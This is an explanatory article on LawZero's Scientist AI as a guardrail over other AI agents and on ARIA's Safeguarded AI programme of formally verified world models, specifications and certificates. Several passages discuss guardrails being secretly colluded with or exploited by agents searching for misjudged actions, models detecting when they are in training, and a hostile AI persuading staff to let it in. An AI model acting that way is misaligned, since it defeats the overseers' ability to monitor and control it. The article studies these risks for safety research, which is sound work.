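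Some of these exclusions matter for LawZero's first planned use of Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a guardrail that would judge whether the actions of other AI systems may cause harm and block them if so. The theorem is relevant to whether the guardrail might secretly cooperate with the agent it monitors. It does not show that the guardrail would recognise a harmful action, especially if the agent searched for actions that the guardrail misjudges. Such a search would be another form of model exploitation. Bengio said in the talk that developers would need to design the agents not to exploit the guardrail in this way.

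### Learning causes without acting

Some critics argue that a system cannot learn what causes what if it never acts. The hospital example partly supports them. Its table fitted two causal models that recommended opposite treatments, so which model had the higher posterior probability would depend on the prior.

Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which an effect comes before its cause. If the hospital's records showed that severity preceded treatment, this would rule out the model in which the drug changed the severity, but it would not reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. More importantly, the records include experiments that other people carried out. If a hospital assigns a drug by coin flip and publishes the results, the Predictor can learn the drug's effect without treating anyone. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that, as records accumulate, they reveal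 as much about causes as observation ever could.

The objection holds for an untested drug. The posterior should be uncertain, and somebody has to run a trial. Bengio describes the system as a theoretical scientist instead of an experimental one, and expects people to use it later to plan experiments. The Scaffold could also search databases or run programs, as long as training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of these actions. Scientist AI could therefore learn about causes, but would depend on others for new experiments.

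### Whether a hidden variable means what its name says

In the press release example, "The drug speeds recovery" is a hidden variable that nobody observes directly. Training might give it a slightly different meaning, such as "Medical authorities say that the drug speeds recovery". Either meaning would explain most of what people write about medicines, and the two differ in truth only when the authorities are wrong. Users would most want the original meaning in those cases, such as when an approved drug turns out to be useless.

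This is part of the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally instead of what people would believe, known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be keeping the hidden variables from drifting in meaning, and he could not completely rule out that they would.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning of a statement, because the same variable must be consistent with many records at once, including translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by people who disagree with one another. A distorted meaning should require a more complicated explanation of these records. They present this as an assumption to be tested, for example by comparing answers to "The drug speeds recovery" and "Doctors say that the drug speeds recovery". The test would need cases where the two statements have different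 answers and the truth is known.

Even if the meanings are right, the Predictor may fail to report something it could have worked out. Bengio accepts this but argues that the Predictor's confident answers will be reliable. The paper defines a failure as a confident answer that the posterior does not support, such as a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, and proves that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask, which is already most of the conclusion, and rare questions can still get confident wrong answers.

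Future harm is uncertain by nature, so a reliable "true" or "false" is not enough for a guardrail. The paper proposes asking about the probability itself. Given the prior and the records, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, so the same argument applies to it.

### Keeping up with other models

Scientist AI has to be capable enough for people to use. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization adds information to the text without removing any, so the Predictor could in principle do everything a next-token predictor does. To predict the next word, a developer could query it on the statement "The next word is 'recovery'" and then repeat the query with every other word in place of "recovery". Bengio and colleagues expect the same network designs, data and computing power to be enough, but have not tested this.

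The approach gives up two advantages. The paper rules out starting from an existing language model, except for experiments, so a developer would have to pay to train a new one on rewritten text. The Predictor also cannot learn from rewards for completing tasks, which contributed much of the recent progress in language models. LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true if accuracy means how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, since a closer match also improves safety. But it does not show that a system trained this way would be as capable as one trained with reinforcement learning.

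A guardrail would have to understand what the code of the agent it monitors does, though it would not have to write code as well as the agent. If its understanding were much worse than the agent's, it would either miss harmful actions or be so uncertain that it blocked many useful ones.

### No published prototype yet

LawZero's research page lists no test of a working Predictor, but the page is incomplete and omits the July 2026 paper, for example. Fornasiere and colleagues write that work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scale.

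The one experiment on the page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers switched off some of a model's internal activations while it processed a sentence, or added random noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers have used the first kind of disturbance in training and sometimes use the second when running a model, LawZero raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is in training. This matters for any safety test that a model might recognise, but the experiment does not test contextualization or consequence invariance.

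Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

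## Safeguarded AI: proving that a system is safe within a formal model of its world

Scientist AI would block an answer if a learned predictor estimated that releasing it raised the risk of harm too much. A stricter approach lets an AI system act only after a program has checked mathematical evidence that the risk is acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named this family of methods guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the idea, but has changed much of the original plan.

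### What a guarantee consists of

The approach combines a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification within the model.

A controller that balances supply and demand on a power grid, for example, might have a world model consisting of equations for power stations, cables, weather and customers. The specification might require the chance of a blackout on any day to stay below 1 in 10,000. A rule about the controller's commands alone, such as a maximum output for each power station, would not be enough, because whether a command causes a blackout depends on the rest of the grid.

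Nobody has to understand how the controller works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a model of the grid may be easier to inspect than the neural network that runs the grid.

The framework covers methods of very different strength, which the paper ranks on three scales.

| | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
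|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

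Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges, crediting better engineering theory with reducing the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The comparison suits a power grid better than a chatbot because engineers can already describe a grid in equations.

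### How errors in the model weaken the proof

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a blackout on any day is at most p within the model. The real grid may behave differently. If the model goes wrong in any given minute with a probability of at most ε, then over n minutes

P(real blackout) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the proof rules out failure, so p is zero. For the grid, let p be 0.01% and n be 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. If ε is one in a million, the real bound is about 0.15%, or 15 times the proved one. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound rises to 76% and is nearly useless. The true risk may be far lower, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

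ε has to come from observation, because no proof can supply it. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in a million minutes, engineers would need about three million minutes of data without a failure, or nearly six years. That result would hold only if the grid stayed the same afterwards, but installing an AI controller changes the grid.

Some uncertainty, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, cannot reasonably be expressed as a probability. Engineers can estimate how often the wind drops, but they may have no good basis for estimating how often a new kind of cyberattack will occur. The model can represent this kind of uncertainty by listing everything that might happen, and the proof must then hold for the worst case.

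### Certificates for physical systems

A grid can follow infinitely many paths, so we cannot prove it safe by checking them one at a time. A Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary by assigning each state a number that falls as the system moves, until the system reaches its target.

Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target of 50 hertz, and suppose the controller halves this difference every second:

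xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ

The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function here because its value falls to a quarter of its previous level each second. This proves, without simulating any paths, that the frequency returns towards its target from any starting point.

Now add a disturbance w of up to 0.1 hertz each second, in either direction:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ

The frequency may never settle, but a barrier function can show that it stays within 0.5 hertz of the target. If the difference is at most 0.2 hertz now, then one second later it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz. A grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of the target therefore stays within that range and never reaches the 0.5 hertz limit. The barrier function is B(x) = |x| − 0.2, which never rises above zero if it starts at or below zero.

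The certificate guarantees safety only if disturbances stay within the limit the proof assumes. If real disturbances can reach 0.3 hertz, the difference can grow from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.55, which exceeds the safety limit in three seconds even though the proof contained no mistake.

For random systems, a function called a supermartingale can bound the chance of failure. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and it does not rise on average. If it starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who plays a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow. The chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, because otherwise the gambler would make money on average.

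Real grids have far too many variables for anyone to guess such a function. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, proposes training neural networks to find certificates and using a small trusted program to check them. Checking a certificate usually takes much less computation than finding one, but it can still be hard because the checker has to confirm the condition in every state, including those missing from the training data. Researchers faced a similar problem with the ACAS Xu networks.

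### Who writes the specification

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's original thesis, suggests limiting the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This works for a system that adds a new risk, but less well for a grid controller. If doing nothing would cause a blackout, a controller that causes a different blackout might count as harming nobody. It would be better to compare the controller with the existing control system, but somebody has to notice that and change the specification.

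A requirement stated as an average can also allow harm to be concentrated on a few people. Suppose a city with 100,000 homes requires that blackouts average no more than 10 minutes per home each year. A controller could meet this target by cutting off one district of 1,000 homes for almost 17 hours and leaving everyone else's power on. A proof that the controller meets the target would be correct, but people in that district would have good reason to object.

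Dalrymple and colleagues say that acceptable risks should ideally be set by collective deliberation. Ammann's thesis treats how people with different and sometimes uncertain preferences can agree on a specification as a research problem. ARIA also wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, because few of the people a grid controller affects could read its specification in a formal language.

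A specification also differs from the cost in LeCun's design, which the planner tries to minimise. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. This reduces the incentive to exploit a badly chosen measure of harm, though a controller that is also rewarded for saving money might still look for gaps in the specification.

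### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. ARIA would adapt leading AI models for three tasks: building world models with human experts, searching for proofs, and training controllers that are easy to verify. The programme would then demonstrate the whole process on a real system, such as a power grid or a supply chain.

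A successful demonstration was also meant to help countries and companies cooperate. Dalrymple argued that they might agree to use superhuman AI only with such safeguards if the research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. If the wait were longer or the benefits smaller, each would be tempted to go ahead without the others.

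ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA then cancelled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

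Later events supported this bet for proofs. In 2026, Claude agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the proofs about 123 software libraries. There is less evidence that general models can do the other jobs in the cancelled plan, such as building a sound model of a power grid or training a controller that is easy to verify.

ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, writes in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA gives a related reason for dropping a planned funding round for physical systems. It had hoped to show that providing access to powerful models through gatekeepers was much safer than through a general chat service.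 ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but concluded that this had proved false.

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application because the need is urgent and results come quickly. AI models that find weaknesses in software help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders also have to install every fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses at once. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and built verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that could carry a crew, which expert attackers could not break. Finding proofs has been the laborious part, and Ammann writes that AI agents are getting good at it. ARIA's programme is meant to test whether these agents can help secure critical software at the necessary scale and speed. Ammann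 also warns that the specification and assumptions remain hard to get right for a real system.

### Projects and results so far

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also accepting further proposals, with funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. The work will run in eight-week stages, and a separate team will attack each verified system. These attacks help check the proof's assumptions, since a successful one would probably reveal something the proof left out.

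The programme's theory side has 22 projects, including one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates and one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Together, the 22 projects are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. At least seven of the projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

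Work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding under the original applications plan. ARIA is letting these projects finish and may extend a few. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but the original plan called for a controller that had a proven safety limit and outperformed existing methods, and ARIA's account of the project does not mention one.

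### One language for different kinds of system

A model of a power grid has to represent switches that are open or closed, voltages that vary continuously, wind that changes at random, and possible attacks that nobody can assign a probability to. Engineers can already describe most of these separately, using differential equations for continuous change, for example, and Markov processes for random steps. It is much harder to combine several of these descriptions in one model and prove something about the whole system.

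In the thesis, Ammann therefore calls for a common framework in which experts can use all these languages and connect the results. A model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. The framework must also represent neural networks, since the controller may be one. ARIA hopes to build it using category theory, the mathematics of how objects and the relations between them combine. Ammann compares the planned framework to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for most modern databases.

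ARIA also wants a new kind of database for the models and proofs. It would accept a change only if any required proof was included, and would recheck only the affected parts. Many AI agents could then work on one large model without breaking each other's results.

For climate science and epidemiology, Ammann expects to check whether models are consistent rather than whether they are correct. This is a significant limit, because researchers can use a common language to find contradictions between two parts of a model, but they would miss a wrong estimate of how a disease spreads if both parts used it.

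### Can anyone model people and biology?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. The basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the greatest dangers from AI involve people, living things and open environments that nobody can describe precisely in symbols. For example, engineers formally verified part of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered the computer's design, not the physical landing.

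Biology is the critics' strongest case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests that before a machine makes a DNA sequence, an AI system could verify that the sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. That would require a model of how molecules cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for about 20 minutes, whereas a virus might take years to have its full effect on a human body. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body it was applied to, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

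Defenders reply that a useful model need not be exact. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, objected to the claim that supporters expect a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The 2024 framework does permit this, but allowing a small probability does not solve the problem in biology, where the difficulty is finding any trustworthy number for it.

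A better reply is that a model can deliberately include everything the real system might do, plus some things it would never do, so that any proof about the model also covers the real system. In the frequency example, a model that allows disturbances of up to 0.1 hertz is safe to use if real ones never exceed 0.08. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people in the same way, by specifying a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The ACAS X proofs used this method by allowing the other aircraft to make any manoeuvre within its physical limits.

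This works when the limits are narrow enough. A pedestrian cannot run at 100 kilometres per hour, so a car can leave enough room for anything the pedestrian might do. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how a person might react to a chatbot. If the model allows every possible reaction, the verifier would have to block every message, because some reader might do something terrible after reading it. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. Another comment there called it "risible" to claim that models can be both reliably cautious and informative enough to be useful. That seems too sweeping, given the aircraft proofs, but it is a fair criticism of proposals to prove that a chatbot will not manipulate anyone.

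Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if accurate world models are possible. However, a dangerous system's own model might be inside a neural network, where experts could not audit it, or might become available only after the danger had arrived.

Another defence is to check the model while the system is running. A monitor compares new measurements with what the model allows, and a backup controller takes over if they disagree. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is. The critic who called cautious models risible overlooked this, praising monitoring as an excellent idea but calling it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. In the frequency example, a disturbance of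 0.3 hertz would move the difference from 0.2 to 0.4. The monitor could detect that the disturbance was too large, and the backup would have about a second to act before the difference reached the limit. A disturbance of more than 0.4 hertz could break the limit at once. Monitoring therefore helps when the first error is visible and survivable, which may not be true of a new virus.

The remaining defence is to choose suitable domains. Dalrymple's thesis recommended problems where scientists agree on the main mechanisms, can measure what matters, and can predict the results despite tiny differences in the starting conditions. Power grids and supply chains largely meet these criteria, while bioterrorism and mass persuasion do not. Software fits even better because a program follows written rules, but proving it safe still requires a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do.

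ARIA's move to cybersecurity therefore avoids many of the critics' objections, though ARIA's stated reasons are urgency and faster feedback. It still hopes to return to physical systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for research on AI safety. Secure software would make it harder for a hostile AI system to break into a water plant, but it would not prevent the system from becoming hostile or from persuading an employee to let it in.

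Critics also pointed out that even a valid proof about a DNA machine would not show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, and ARIA now includes this problem among its research questions. Ammann writes that verified systems can be useful across organisations only if outsiders have good reason to believe the proof is about the system they are using, and that it must sometimes be possible to give them this assurance without revealing private information. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether progress beyond cybersecurity will justify another round of applications that year.
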